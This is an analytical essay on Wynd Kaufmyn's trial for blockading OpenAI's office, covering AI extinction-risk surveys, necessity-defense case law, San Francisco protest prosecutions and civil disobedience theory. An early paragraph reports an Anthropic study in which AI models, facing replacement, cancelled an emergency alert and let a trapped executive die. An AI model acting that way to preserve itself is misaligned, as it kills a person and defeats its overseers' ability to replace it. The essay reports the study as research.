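Russell's argument is good because it does not depend on anyone's exact estimate of the risk. It still relies on his limit on acceptable risk, which one can reasonably dispute. Unlike asteroids, AI might cure diseases or help prevent other catastrophes, and people routinely accept more danger for a larger benefit. But this objection would have to justify a limit thousands of times higher to make much difference, and most of the people who would bear the risk have never agreed to it.

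Russell also cited experiments, saying there was evidence that AI systems would let human beings die rather than be switched off. PC Gamer suggested that he meant, among other things, an Anthropic study in which researchers gave models control of emergency alerts in an invented company and told them that an executive, now trapped in a room running out of oxygen, planned to replace them. Many of the models canceled the alert that would have saved him. The researchers had built the scenario to make harmful behavior likely, and they reported no such case in real use. The result is still troubling, but Anthropic published it in June 2025, four months after the blockade, so it cannot have influenced what Kaufmyn believed at the time.

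In the transcript, Russell attributes an estimate of 25 percent to the economist Daron Acemoglu, which looks wrong because Acemoglu is better known for doubting dramatic predictions about AI. Russell or the transcriber may have confused him with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who a few months earlier had publicly given a 25 percent chance of things going very badly. Amodei's estimate also covered bad outcomes in general, not only extinction.

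A prosecutor could have used several of Russell's views against Kaufmyn without disputing the danger. Russell has long called for tighter government regulation of AI in lectures, books and open letters, which suggests that Kaufmyn had lawful alternatives. He also testified in the deposition that the head of Google DeepMind had described a race that the companies could not pull out of. This helps explain why appealing to OpenAI's conscience might not work, but it also suggests that competitors would continue even if OpenAI stopped.

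### How likely experts think extinction is

The necessity test depends on what people knew in February 2025, so the surveys published before then matter most. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences. Some of them estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was 14.4 percent because a minority gave very large numbers.

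Only about 15 percent of the people contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The wording also affected the answers. The median doubled to 10 percent when the question was about extinction caused by humans losing control of AI systems, with no time limit. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so a logically consistent group would have given a lower number for this narrower question. The answers are therefore better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than of how large it is.

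Professional forecasters were less worried. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 participants spent months exchanging arguments about threats to humanity. The AI experts among them put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, put it at 0.38 percent. The discussions did little to narrow this gap. The superforecasters have the better record on short-range questions, but no one has a track record of predicting extinction risks decades ahead.

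| Source | Date of estimate | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Late 2023 | 5% (median) | 100 years |
| AI experts (Karger and colleagues) | 2022 | 3% (median) | By 2100 |
| Superforecasters (Karger and colleagues) | 2022 | 0.38% (median) | By 2100 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | 30 years |
| Stop AI press release | October 2024 | Over 99% | None given |

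Stop AI's figure is far from all the others. The rest vary by a factor of about 50, but even the lowest, a 0.38 percent chance of human extinction, is higher than people would accept from another technology, such as a power station.

Some prominent researchers reject the claim altogether. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." He argued that language models could not really reason or plan and did not understand the physical world. He also argued that intelligence does not bring with it a wish to dominate, and that engineers would build safe goals into more capable machines. The first argument is weaker now, because models have since become much better at reasoning and planning. His other arguments hold up better,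 but they answer only part of the worry. A machine with no wish to dominate could still harm people while pursuing some other goal, as in Bostrom's paperclip example, and LeCun and Russell disagree about whether engineers can reliably build in safe goals.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a different objection in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They concluded that the published percentages for extinction from AI are guesses that look like measurements, because there are no past cases and no accepted theory to base them on. By contrast, forecasters can estimate the chance of an earthquake from past earthquakes, and the chance of an asteroid strike from past strikes and physics.

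Russell would agree with much of this. He testified that he did not know where the widely quoted estimates came from. But the Princeton researchers think governments should not restrict a technology based on risk estimates nobody can justify, while Russell thinks companies should not build it until they can justify a very low estimate of the risk. They disagree about who has to prove their case. For the necessity defense in a criminal trial, the law puts that burden on the defendant.

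### Whether extinction was imminent

All this evidence supports the claim that the risk was real, but the evidence that extinction was close is much weaker. None of the probabilities in the table covers a period as short as Kaufmyn's one to three years. If we spread Hinton's 10 to 20 percent evenly over 30 years, the chance in the first three is about 1 to 2 percent. Even that is probably too high, because the danger comes mainly from systems more capable than any that existed when he spoke.

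Kaufmyn's case for urgency therefore depended on how soon companies would build such systems, and their own leaders gave her some support. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood the term. On February 11, eleven days before the blockade, Amodei predicted AI systems comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Both men had commercial reasons to sound confident, since they were raising enormous sums. But the rapid progress of the following two years suggests that dismissing their claims as salesmanship would have been a mistake.

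Other researchers, surveyed by Grace and colleagues, expected a longer wait. They gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Multiplying that 10 percent by their 5 percent chance of catastrophe gives a risk of about half of one percent by the end of 2027. This estimate is crude because the 5 percent was not conditional on the machines arriving early, which would leave less time to make them safe. Amodei's dates and Hinton's odds would give a figure many times higher.

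Altman and Amodei predicted that AGI would arrive soon, not that everyone would die soon. To conclude that everyone would die soon, a juror would also have to believe that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence, that people would lose control of it, and that it would kill them within a year or two. Russell could explain why each of these steps was possible, but he put no date on any of them in the published parts of his deposition. His limit of 1 in 100 million a year is a standard for deciding when a risk is too high to accept, and a company could exceed it by a factor of a million while the disaster was still decades away.

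At the Oakland trial, 14 months after the blockade, Musk testified that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as 2027. This was another prediction about AI's capabilities, not about extinction.

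## Earlier protest trials and the claim to be first

Long before the OpenAI blockade, people who broke the law to stop wars, oil pipelines and coal plants argued, as Kaufmyn did, that they were preventing something much worse than trespass. Courts have usually kept that argument from juries, but they have allowed it in some cases that had features Kaufmyn's lacked.

### A tax office in Tucson

On December 4, 1989, about 30 people went into an Internal Revenue Service office in Tucson, Arizona. They splashed fake blood on the counters, walls and carpet and chanted that American tax dollars should stay out of El Salvador, where the United States was backing the government in a civil war. Police repeatedly ordered them to leave. Prosecutors charged Gregory Schoon and two others with obstructing the office and disobeying a federal officer. The three offered testimony about conditions in El Salvador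 and argued that their protest was necessary to prevent more bloodshed there. The trial judge accepted that they had acted out of humanitarian concern but rejected the defense and convicted them.

On appeal, in *United States v. Schoon* (1991), Judge Boochever of the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions and held that necessity is never a defense to indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law one does not object to in order to protest something else. The Tucson protesters, for example, did not object to the rules about behavior in tax offices. He could have ruled on narrower grounds, since the danger was not immediate and the protesters had lawful options.

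Boochever reasoned that a policy Congress has lawfully adopted cannot count as a harm in court. He also reasoned that the fake-blood protest in Tucson could not end the aid unless Congress acted, and that asking Congress to change its mind is always a lawful alternative, however unlikely it is to work. He suspected that defendants in such cases mostly wanted to air their political grievances in court.

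That suspicion fits Stop AI fairly well, since the group had hoped for a trial partly for the publicity. But Kaufmyn sat in front of the company whose work she feared, while the tax clerks in Tucson had nothing to do with El Salvador. Boochever's point about lawful policies also has little force against her, because Congress had voted for the aid but no legislature has voted for superintelligence. His points about persuasion and lawful alternatives are harder for her to answer, and they match the weaknesses of her defense under California law.

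*Schoon* binds only federal courts in the western states, so Judge Begert, a state judge in San Francisco, did not have to follow it. Its rule is also broader than necessary. Even if a disaster were certain to arrive before Congress could meet, Boochever's rule would treat a letter to Congress as an adequate alternative. A judge who thinks a danger is too remote can refuse the defense for that reason, without ruling it out in advance for all such protesters.

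### Oil and coal in Washington State

On October 11, 2016, Ken Ward, who had spent about 40 years in the environmental movement, broke into a pipeline site in Skagit County, Washington, and closed a valve, temporarily stopping the flow of oil from Canada's tar sands. The trial judge did not let him plead necessity. The first jury deadlocked, and a second convicted him of burglary but could not agree on a sabotage charge.

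In *State v. Ward* (2019), the Washington Court of Appeals reversed the conviction, holding that the trial judge had violated Ward's constitutional right to present a defense. Ward had offered evidence about climate change, his decades of lawful campaigning, and the past success of civil disobedience. The court thought jurors should decide whether he reasonably believed he needed to close the valve.

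The Washington Supreme Court went further two years later. George Taylor, a Lutheran minister, had stood on railroad tracks in Spokane to protest trains carrying coal and oil. A local judge agreed to let him argue necessity, but the county prosecutor, Lawrence Haskell, persuaded a higher court to overrule that decision. In *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court* (2021), the supreme court sided with Taylor. It held that a lawful alternative counts only if it is effective. To show that an alternative is ineffective, a defendant can point to having tried it, having had no time to try it, or a history of futile attempts.

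This is nearly the opposite of *Weller*, the California case about leafleters at Lockheed, in which Justice White held that nobody can exhaust political remedies. Washington's necessity defense is also broader in two ways that would have mattered to Kaufmyn. Its elements do not include an emergency, and it covers acts meant to "avoid or minimize" a harm, so a defendant need not believe she can prevent all of it.

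Even in Washington, Kaufmyn would have had a weaker case than Ward or Taylor. Ward stopped the flow of oil by closing a valve, while nobody has shown that the chain stopped any work. Ward could also describe 40 years of lawful effort on the same cause. Kaufmyn was a longtime activist, but no published account describes her lobbying or petitioning about AI before she joined the blockade.

Kaufmyn could have cited other people's failed attempts to regulate AI by lawful means. In September 2024, five months before the blockade, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the largest AI models. OpenAI had opposed it. But one veto is weak evidence that lawful efforts were futile, and the state enacted a milder law, SB 53, a year later. That law is far from a ban, but it does suggest that lawful politics was slow and disappointing rather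 than hopeless.

Both Washington decisions concerned only whether the defendant could present the defense. Neither court decided that Ward or Taylor was innocent.

### The chimney at Kingsnorth

Juries sometimes acquit protesters. In October 2007, Greenpeace activists climbed the 200-meter chimney of Kingsnorth, a coal-fired power station in Kent, England, hoping to shut the station down. They painted the prime minister's first name, "Gordon", down the chimney and had meant to add "bin it". Prosecutors charged six of them with causing about £30,000 of criminal damage. James Hansen, a leading NASA climate scientist, testified for the defense about the damage the station's emissions would do. In September 2008, a jury at Maidstone Crown Court acquitted all six.

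In both the Kingsnorth trial and Kaufmyn's, a famous scientist told jurors about a danger to the world, and the defendants admitted what they had done. But the Kingsnorth activists relied on a lawful excuse in the Criminal Damage Act 1971 rather than a general necessity defense. The excuse covers people who damage property to protect other property that they honestly believe is in immediate need of protection, even if that belief is unreasonable. Once the defendants had raised it, the prosecution had to disprove it. Kaufmyn had to prove necessity herself, including that a reasonable person would have shared her belief.

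The harm was different too. Kingsnorth was burning coal on the day of the protest, and Hansen could connect its emissions to warming that scientists had already measured, whereas Russell could not point to evidence that OpenAI had begun to cause an extinction. The British statute also excuses only damage to property, so it would not obviously help someone accused of trespassing or refusing to leave.

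British courts have since been much less welcoming. In 2024, Judge Hehir tried five supporters of Just Stop Oil, the group on which Stop AI modeled its blockades, for conspiring to block the M25 motorway around London. According to Worthington's *After Punitive Sentences of Climate Activists* (2024), Hehir let the defendants briefly state their beliefs but ruled that evidence about climate change could play no part in their defense. The prosecution had even agreed that climate change was an "existential threat to humanity". The jury convicted them, and Hehir imposed prison terms of four and five years, which an appeal court later shortened.

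Defendants can lack a legal defense even when both sides agree that humanity is in danger. Even if Russell had convinced every juror that AI might kill everyone, Kaufmyn would still have needed a legal rule that made the danger relevant to her guilt.

### The Golden Gate Bridge trial

The closest comparison is another San Francisco trial, of seven people who had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge to protest the war in Gaza. The jury in that case started deliberating on June 5, 2026, the week Kaufmyn's trial began. Brooke Jenkins's office prosecuted both cases.

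On the morning of April 15, 2024, the day federal taxes were due, protesters drove onto the Golden Gate Bridge from Marin County and stopped their cars in a row across the southbound lanes. Some locked their arms together inside pipes. They held up traffic for about four hours. Jenkins charged 26 people that August. According to KQED's *Golden Gate Bridge Protesters Plead Not Guilty to Felony and Misdemeanor Charges*, eight of them faced felony conspiracy charges, 18 faced misdemeanors, and the group as a whole faced more than 1,000 counts of false imprisonment for the drivers stuck in the jam.

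In November 2024, before the case reached a jury, a judge dismissed three-quarters of the charges, by the defense's count, and dropped one felony defendant, according to SFist's *Judge dismisses most charges against Gaza protesters who blocked the Golden Gate* (2024). The 18 people charged with misdemeanors had their cases dismissed or entered diversion, in which a defendant avoids a conviction by completing conditions such as community service. That left seven defendants. Six faced up to 14 years in prison and one faced 15, according to Mission Local (2026).

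Their lawyers did not dispute the blockade but argued that the protesters thought it was legally protected because it was necessary to save lives in Gaza. At the time, Israel was considering an invasion of Rafah, a city where about a million displaced people were sheltering. The lawyers said the protesters had already called their representatives and joined marches without success, according to KQED's *Golden Gate Bridge Gaza Protesters* (2026).

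This case was stronger than Kaufmyn's on two elements of the necessity defense. People in Gaza were already dying, and the feared invasion was weeks away rather than years. The defendants could also name the lawful steps they had tried. The case was at least as weak on causation, because drivers in San Francisco had no power over the Israeli army, and the blockade could help Gaza only by changing the minds of American politicians.

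Judge Teresa Caffese refused to instruct the jury on necessity, but she let jurors hear a good deal about Gaza, including the words of Hind Rajab, a six-year-old girl killed there in 2024. Begert, a judge of the same court, may have done the same in those weeks with Russell's testimony, admitting it without letting jurors treat it as an excuse.

Angela Roze, who prosecuted the bridge case, told jurors that the defendants' motive might have been to stop a genocide but that their intent was to stop traffic. As evidence of intent, she cited their meeting the night before to assign roles and their research into legal justifications. Roze argued that this research showed the protesters knew they were breaking the law, although the appeal court in *Hsiung*, the animal rights case decided that April, treated legal advice as possible evidence of an honest mistake about the law. Stop AI had planned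 since 2024 to plead necessity, and a prosecutor could have used that plan against Kaufmyn in the same way Roze used the research.

On July 2, the jury convicted all seven of misdemeanors, including four counts of false imprisonment and one of obstructing a thoroughfare. It deadlocked on conspiracy, with ten of the twelve jurors favoring conviction. Roze later announced that her office would drop the undecided charges, according to Richmondside.

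| | Kaufmyn | Bridge defendants |
|---|---|---|
| What they blocked | The front doors of a closed office on a Saturday | Southbound lanes of a major bridge on a Monday morning |
| Gravest charge | Misdemeanor | Felony conspiracy |
| Maximum before trial | About a year in jail | 14 years, or 15 for one defendant |
| Necessity instruction | Not reported | Refused |
| Trespass to interfere with a business | Guilty | Deadlocked, 11 to 1 for acquittal |
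| Sentence | 14 days, of which she had to serve seven | 30 days, up to 15 of them in a work program |
| After sentencing | Went to jail | Free while they appeal |

The split on trespass is the most surprising difference, since the bridge protesters interfered with far more than Kaufmyn did. The jurors may not have considered a public bridge a business, or may have thought the protesters meant to stop drivers rather than the agency that collects the tolls. Stop AI clearly meant to interfere with OpenAI, which is a business.

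### Whether San Francisco now punishes protest more harshly

The bridge defendants' lawyer Jeff Wozniak called the felony charges an "unprecedented charging decision" meant to discourage future protests. Bobbie Stein, a San Francisco defense lawyer, wrote in 48 Hills' *Jenkins sends a Trump-like message with bridge protester trial* (2026) that the city's prosecutors used to decline such cases or let protesters earn a dismissal through community service, and that they rarely if ever pursued conspiracy charges. According to Stein, this changed after voters removed the city's progressive district attorney in 2022.

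There is some evidence for this. Mission Local reported that protesters who blocked the bridge in 1989, during the AIDS epidemic, and in 2020, after the killing of George Floyd, did not face felony charges, but it described those disruptions as comparatively minor. The case of 78 people arrested after a pro-Palestinian blockade of the Bay Bridge is better evidence. KQED reported that a judge gave them community service and a small amount of restitution instead of a trial, and that Jenkins said she had to accept this outcome but did not support it. If the decision had been hers, many more protesters would presumably have gone to trial.

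Jenkins's office has defended its approach by pointing to planning and harm. The office said participants in the bridge protest had assigned roles meant to cause as much disruption as possible and, unlike earlier groups, had not sought a permit. The permit argument is weak, because no agency would have issued one for a four-hour roadblock. The argument about harm is much stronger. Prosecutors told the jury that people had missed medical appointments and shifts at work, and the bridge lost about $160,000 in tolls. The California Highway Patrol had also recommended some felony charges, according to the Golden Gate Bridge District's *Statement on the April 15, 2024, Protest on the Golden Gate Bridge*, though the final decision was the District Attorney's.

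Stein's complaint about the bridge sentence is less convincing. Stein describes it as 30 days of "actual jail time", but the defendants can serve half of it in a work program, and with credit for time in custody they will probably spend no more than 15 days in jail. The sentence seems to have been harsher than the prosecution wanted. Mark Goldfeder, a lawyer who thought it too lenient, said prosecutors had asked for only 16 days, according to JNS's *Legal expert slams leniency of 30-day sentence for anti-Israel protesters*. If so, Jenkins is responsible for the charges but not the length of the jail term.

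Prosecutors outside San Francisco have also brought felony charges against protesters. In nearby Santa Clara County, prosecutors tried Stanford students who had barricaded themselves inside university offices in June 2024. The jury deadlocked in February 2026, 9 to 3 for conviction on vandalism and 8 to 4 for conviction on conspiracy to trespass, according to WTOP's *Jury deadlocked in the trial of Stanford students charged after pro-Palestinian protests* (2026).

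Kaufmyn's prosecution adds little to the criticism of Jenkins. California prosecutors can charge conspiracy, which can be a felony, when people agree to commit a misdemeanor. Stop AI had planned its sit-down openly, yet Jenkins's office charged Kaufmyn only with misdemeanors. Critics could still ask why she had to stand trial when 18 of the bridge protesters did not. No one has reported whether she was offered diversion. She might have turned it down, since she and her co-defendants wanted a public trial.

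Settling whether the office has become harsher would require counting its protest cases year by year and comparing how they ended, and nobody has published such a count. The bridge case makes a change in charging seem likely, at least for large blockades, but a week in jail for refusing to leave a doorway isn't strong evidence of one.

### First Stop AI member tried in San Francisco

Stop AI and the press have described Kaufmyn's case as the first of its kind in several ways. The narrowest claim comes from Gazetteer SF, which reported that she was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in the city, although police had arrested several others since 2024. Nothing in the public record contradicts this. The person most likely to have been tried earlier is Reichstadter, whom prosecutors charged before Kaufmyn's trial, but there is no report that a jury has heard his case.

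### First jury asked about extinction from AI

In late 2025 the group predicted that the trial would be the first in human history "where a jury of normal people are asked about the extinction threat".

The jury in the Oakland lawsuit heard about the threat first, from Elon Musk. Russell also told those jurors about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*. Stop AI could fairly reply that nobody asked those jurors about extinction.

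The same reply is a problem for Stop AI, because Kaufmyn's jurors had to consider the danger only if Begert gave the necessity instruction, and even then they did not have to make a finding on it.

Kaufmyn's trial is probably the first known criminal trial in which a defendant set out to excuse a crime by arguing that AI threatened human extinction. This more cautious claim relies on Gazetteer SF's report of what her lawyer planned to argue, not on a ruling that nobody has made public.

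### First person jailed for protesting AI

This claim made Kaufmyn briefly famous. The San Francisco Standard stated it without qualification in a headline, while IBTimes UK wrote more carefully that she "is believed to be" the first. Taken literally, the claim is false, because Reichstadter was in San Francisco County Jail in December 2025, eight months before Kaufmyn surrendered.

His detention without bond still counts as being jailed, even though it came before any trial. Kaufmyn's case differs because a judge sentenced her to jail after a conviction. The political scientist Markus Holdo correctly describes her as the first person "to be sentenced to jail" for protesting AI (*Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, 2026).

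It is harder to decide what counts as a protest against "AI" than what counts as being "jailed". Communities across the United States have been fighting the construction of data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI systems run. By August 3, 2026, reporters had counted at least 37 arrests connected with these protests that year, according to Wilkins (2026), in *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers*. In one case, Pablo Payan, a maintenance manager, refused to give his name before speaking at a public meeting in Hobart, Indiana, about a planned Amazon data center. Police arrested him for criminal trespass and disorderly conduct while removing him.

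Some people oppose data centers because they fear AI, but many others object to the noise, the electricity bills or the loss of farmland. Only some of these opponents can reasonably be called anti-AI protesters. Other protests are just as hard to classify. In April 2024, for example, police arrested nine Google employees who had occupied company offices to protest a contract to supply Israel with cloud computing and AI services.

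*Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office on August 10, 2026, after a two-hour occupation. They were protesting against AI at an office of the same company, but Kaufmyn began her term four days later, which left no time to try or sentence them first. None of the published accounts of these arrests describes a jail sentence that came before Kaufmyn's.

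Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) goes further, reporting that her conviction "is held to be" the first over anti-AI activity of any kind. This is the least secure of the claims, because a person arrested at a protest can plead guilty to a minor offense and pay a fine without a reporter hearing about it. There have been dozens of arrests at data centers alone, so an earlier conviction would not be surprising. Ruling this out would require searching local court records around the country, and no outlet has described doing so. A jail sentence is more likely to attract attention, so the claim about sentencing is safer, though not certain.

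The phrase "for protesting" is also imprecise, because the jury convicted Kaufmyn over the blockade. Protest was her reason for breaking the law rather than the crime itself. Holdo quotes Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, calling it farcical that a 69-year-old woman should go to jail "for non-violent protesting" while the heads of AI companies do not.

Kaufmyn is the first person *known* to have received a jail *sentence* for a crime committed during a protest against the development of advanced AI.

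### What the verdict binds

None of these firsts makes Kaufmyn's case a legal precedent. A jury decides one case and gives no reasons, so its verdict sets no rule for other courts. Precedent comes from the published opinions of appeal courts, such as *Haskell*, which binds every trial judge in Washington. The Kingsnorth acquittal was a jury verdict, so it did not require any British judge to let later climate protesters use the same argument.

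Begert's rulings do not bind other courts either. If he allowed the necessity defense, another judge in the same courthouse could refuse it in an identical case. Another judge could also decline to follow his dismissal of the charge of interfering with a business. An appeal could change this only if the reviewing judges published their opinion, which they seldom do in misdemeanor cases. *Weber*, the San Diego case about nuclear protesters, was one of the exceptions.

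People use the word "precedent" more loosely outside court. River Allen, one of the bridge defendants, told supporters that the jury had prevented a dangerous precedent by refusing to convict on conspiracy. The deadlock spared the seven defendants a conviction on that charge, but prosecutors can still bring it against the next group that blocks a bridge.

Reichstadter put the chain on the door on February 22, and Kaufmyn sat in front of it. If he ever stands trial for this, prosecutors will have to prove the case against him from the beginning, and his jury could acquit him on the same evidence that convicted her.

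## Whether the blockade was justified civil disobedience

A person can be guilty of trespass and still have acted rightly. Courts across the American South convicted civil rights protesters in the 1960s, and most people now think those protesters were justified. The verdict on Wynd Kaufmyn therefore doesn't settle whether she was morally right to sit in front of OpenAI's door. Sam Kirchner told the crowd that afternoon that the blockade was civil disobedience. Philosophers have given that term a fairly exact meaning and have tried to work out when such lawbreaking is justified.

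### What counts as civil disobedience

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known definition of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in a part reprinted as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*. He describes it as “a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law”, usually meant to change a law or government policy.

Rawls uses "public" to mean that protesters act openly and give fair notice. They must also appeal to principles of justice that citizens share, not just to their religion or their own interests. He excludes violence mainly because civil disobedience is an appeal to the majority, and people who injure others are doing more than appealing. Protesters must also be willing to accept the legal consequences, which shows what he calls fidelity to law, a respect for the legal system as a whole even while breaking one of its rules.

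Rawls distinguishes civil disobedience from "militant action and obstruction". In his account, militants have given up on the majority's sense of justice, so they use disruption to force a change and may try to escape the penalty. He thinks militant action is sometimes justified, but his theory covers only protest in a "nearly just" society, a democracy that is mostly fair but still commits some serious wrongs.

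Martin Luther King Jr. had set similar conditions eight years earlier. In *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), which he wrote after his arrest for marching against segregation without a permit, King argued that people should break unjust laws only if they do it openly, act with love, and are ready to accept the punishment. But he was more comfortable with pressure than Rawls was. He wanted to create a crisis that would force a community to negotiate after it had refused, and he and his colleagues planned their campaign for the Easter shopping season, when Birmingham's merchants could lose a lot of sales.

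Kimberley Brownlee and Candice Delmas, who review the later debates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, have each revised Rawls's account. Brownlee emphasizes that lawbreakers act on sincere conviction and try to communicate with an audience. She allows secrecy if they take responsibility afterwards, and some violence, but not coercion. Delmas keeps the word "civil" for roughly the acts Rawls had in mind, but argues that "uncivil" disobedience, which may be covert, violent, evasive or offensive, can sometimes be justified too. In an essay in *Protest and Dissent*, she adds that Rawls's account does not fit even the civil rights campaigns that inspired it. If she is right, a protest that fails one of his conditions is not necessarily wrong.

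### How the blockade compares

The blockade was public by almost any standard. Stop AI advertised it, announced that people would risk arrest, and explained it through a bullhorn. Some philosophers think civil disobedience shouldn't require advance notice because notice lets the police prevent the protest, but here the police arrived only after OpenAI called them.

The group also appealed to a principle nearly everyone shares, that nobody may gamble with other people's lives. But Kaufmyn also told Democracy Now! from jail that technology executives care only about being “uploaded and made immortal”, a complaint most citizens would not recognize.

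Kaufmyn was sincere, and civil disobedience does not require correct convictions. But it does require deliberately breaking the law, so someone who thinks she is obeying the law is not engaged in it. A protester who took Guido Reichstadter's “right of necessity” literally may therefore not qualify. After the California appeal court's decision in *Hsiung*, an honest belief that the blockade was legal might have helped Kaufmyn in court, but the more firmly she held that belief, the less her act would count as civil disobedience. Rawls allows protesters to hope that a court will side with them, provided they would oppose the law or policy even if it ruled against them. Stop AI fits this description because it kept protesting after the arrests.

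Nobody reported an injury or a threat at the blockade. Philosophers disagree about whether damaging property is violence, but the protesters apparently damaged none. The only known damage was to their own chain, which the police cut. Rawls also warns that interfering with other people's liberties makes a protest look less like an appeal. Locking a door can interfere with those liberties, although it matters less when the office is closed.

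Kaufmyn's view of the country fits Rawls's theory less well. Holdo recounts her saying that the technology billionaires were creating a “dystopian fascist surveillance police state”. Someone who believes this may not think she lives in a nearly just society, and in that respect Kaufmyn resembles Rawls's militant. But unlike the militant, she came to court, served her sentence and then hoped to persuade legislators. If we judge the act rather than Kaufmyn's opinions, the blockade was civil disobedience, though the chain leaves some doubt.

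### Pleading not guilty

Kaufmyn said she was willing to accept the consequences, but she pleaded not guilty, argued that her conduct was excusable, and planned to challenge the order to stay 20 yards from OpenAI. She can seem to want credit for accepting punishment while trying to avoid it.

Rawls says in a note that protesters may contest the charge in court and do not have to regard the punishment as deserved, but they accept the legal system's authority to decide. Delmas thinks that protesters must submit to arrest and prosecution, but that they may defend themselves and complain about the sentence. The philosopher Piero Moraro goes further and argues that they *should* plead not guilty, because a guilty plea concedes that the protest wronged the public. A defendant who pleads not guilty may also get to explain herself to a jury, and reaching an audience is the point of civil disobedience.

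King fought his punishment too. His Good Friday march in Birmingham violated a court order, and he and other leaders appealed their contempt convictions to the US Supreme Court. They lost in 1967, and King went to jail.

Challenging the stay-away order in court fits this pattern, since it asks a judge to change the order instead of defying it. Ignoring the order, as Reichstadter allegedly ignored an earlier one, breaks the law again. It could still be civil disobedience, as King's march was, if the person does it openly and accepts the consequences. Kirchner's failure to appear in court is much harder to reconcile with accepting the consequences, although he disappeared during a personal crisis and nobody knows his reasons.

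In 2024, Remmelt Ellen hoped that an acquittal might leave the group free to go on blocking doors, which is harder to reconcile with civil disobedience. Rawls thought that protesters prove their sincerity by accepting the legal consequences, and a group that hopes to remove those consequences offers less proof. This doesn't count for much against Kaufmyn, who expected about 30 days in jail and surrendered on time to serve her two-week sentence.

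### Persuasion and coercion

Protesters persuade people by giving them a reason to change their minds, and coerce them by making it hard or impossible to carry on as before. If Stop AI's members had sat beside OpenAI's entrance while employees walked past, they would have been sending a message. If they had chained the door so engineers could not reach their desks, they would have been trying to stop the work whether or not the engineers agreed.

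One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the protest would have been worth doing if nobody had heard about it. Ken Ward would still have thought it worth closing an oil pipeline, because less oil would have flowed. An activist who takes a sick hen from a farm also achieves something even if nobody finds out. But chaining the door of a closed office would have accomplished nothing if nobody had seen it.

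By this test, the February blockade was mainly a message. Kirchner did state a coercive aim when he told the crowd that the group would try to prevent OpenAI from building AGI. The chain was also a coercive tool, but the protesters used it when there was hardly anyone to coerce. The weekday blockades of 2024 were closer to coercion.

If the chain had stopped some work, though, Brownlee would have reason to deny that the blockade was civil disobedience. King probably would not have objected on that ground alone, since he came to think that appeals to conscience needed “constructive coercive power” behind them. Birmingham's merchants, for example, were unlikely to take down their segregation signs merely because someone asked.

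Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, was more worried about coercion. He objected that a minority that makes a policy too burdensome to continue is blackmailing the majority. In the 1980s he examined the protests against new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, the closest parallel to Stop AI's campaign. He thought civil disobedience over such an issue was very hard to justify, whatever one believed about the missiles. Richard Norman explains in a reply, also called *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, that Dworkin challenged supporters of this kind of disobedience to produce a theory that could accept it.

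Stop AI could answer that it has the majority on its side. In a press release for a later protest, Stop AI (2025) claimed to exercise “the will of the people”. The group cited a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 63 percent of Americans said regulators should actively try to prevent superintelligence, and 76 percent said that keeping AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities should be an important policy goal.

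These poll numbers weaken the charge of blackmail, since a group that pressures a company to do what most people want is not overruling them. But people can want regulators to act without wanting private citizens to chain doors, and the quoted questions did not cover whether the government should close OpenAI. The poll is also a problem for Stop AI, because if almost two-thirds of the public already agreed with its central aim, ordinary politics should have looked unusually promising.

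### Breaking one law to protest another

In 1960, four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked for service. This was direct disobedience, because they broke the rule they opposed. Kaufmyn's disobedience was indirect, because she does not oppose the trespass law she broke.

Southern prosecutors often charged lunch-counter protesters with trespass too, so the type of charge does not distinguish the sit-ins from the blockade. But those protesters objected to the use of trespass law to keep Black customers out, while Stop AI did not claim that the public has a right to sit in OpenAI's doorway.

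Most philosophers accept indirect disobedience, which means breaking a law other than the one being protested, because people often cannot break the law or policy they oppose. Opponents of a foreign war, for example, usually have no way to disobey it themselves. Kaufmyn was protesting the absence of a law against building superintelligence, so she had no such law to break. It would be unreasonable to fault her merely for breaking trespass law instead.

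Indirect disobedience has drawbacks. Anyone who saw the Greensboro students could understand their complaint, but someone walking past a chained office door would have to read the signs. The store could also have ended the dispute by serving coffee, whereas OpenAI's staff could not have satisfied Stop AI at the door that Saturday, because the group wanted the company to close.

The blockade did at least target the right building, unlike the protest at the Tucson tax office in *Schoon*.

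### The argument for the blockade

None of this shows that the blockade was justified. The case for it runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI's work puts everyone's lives at risk without their consent.
2. Lawful means are inadequate to stop it in time.
3. Blocking the door is proportionate to the danger.
4. Blocking the door may help.
5. Therefore, it is permissible to block the door.

#### Risk without consent

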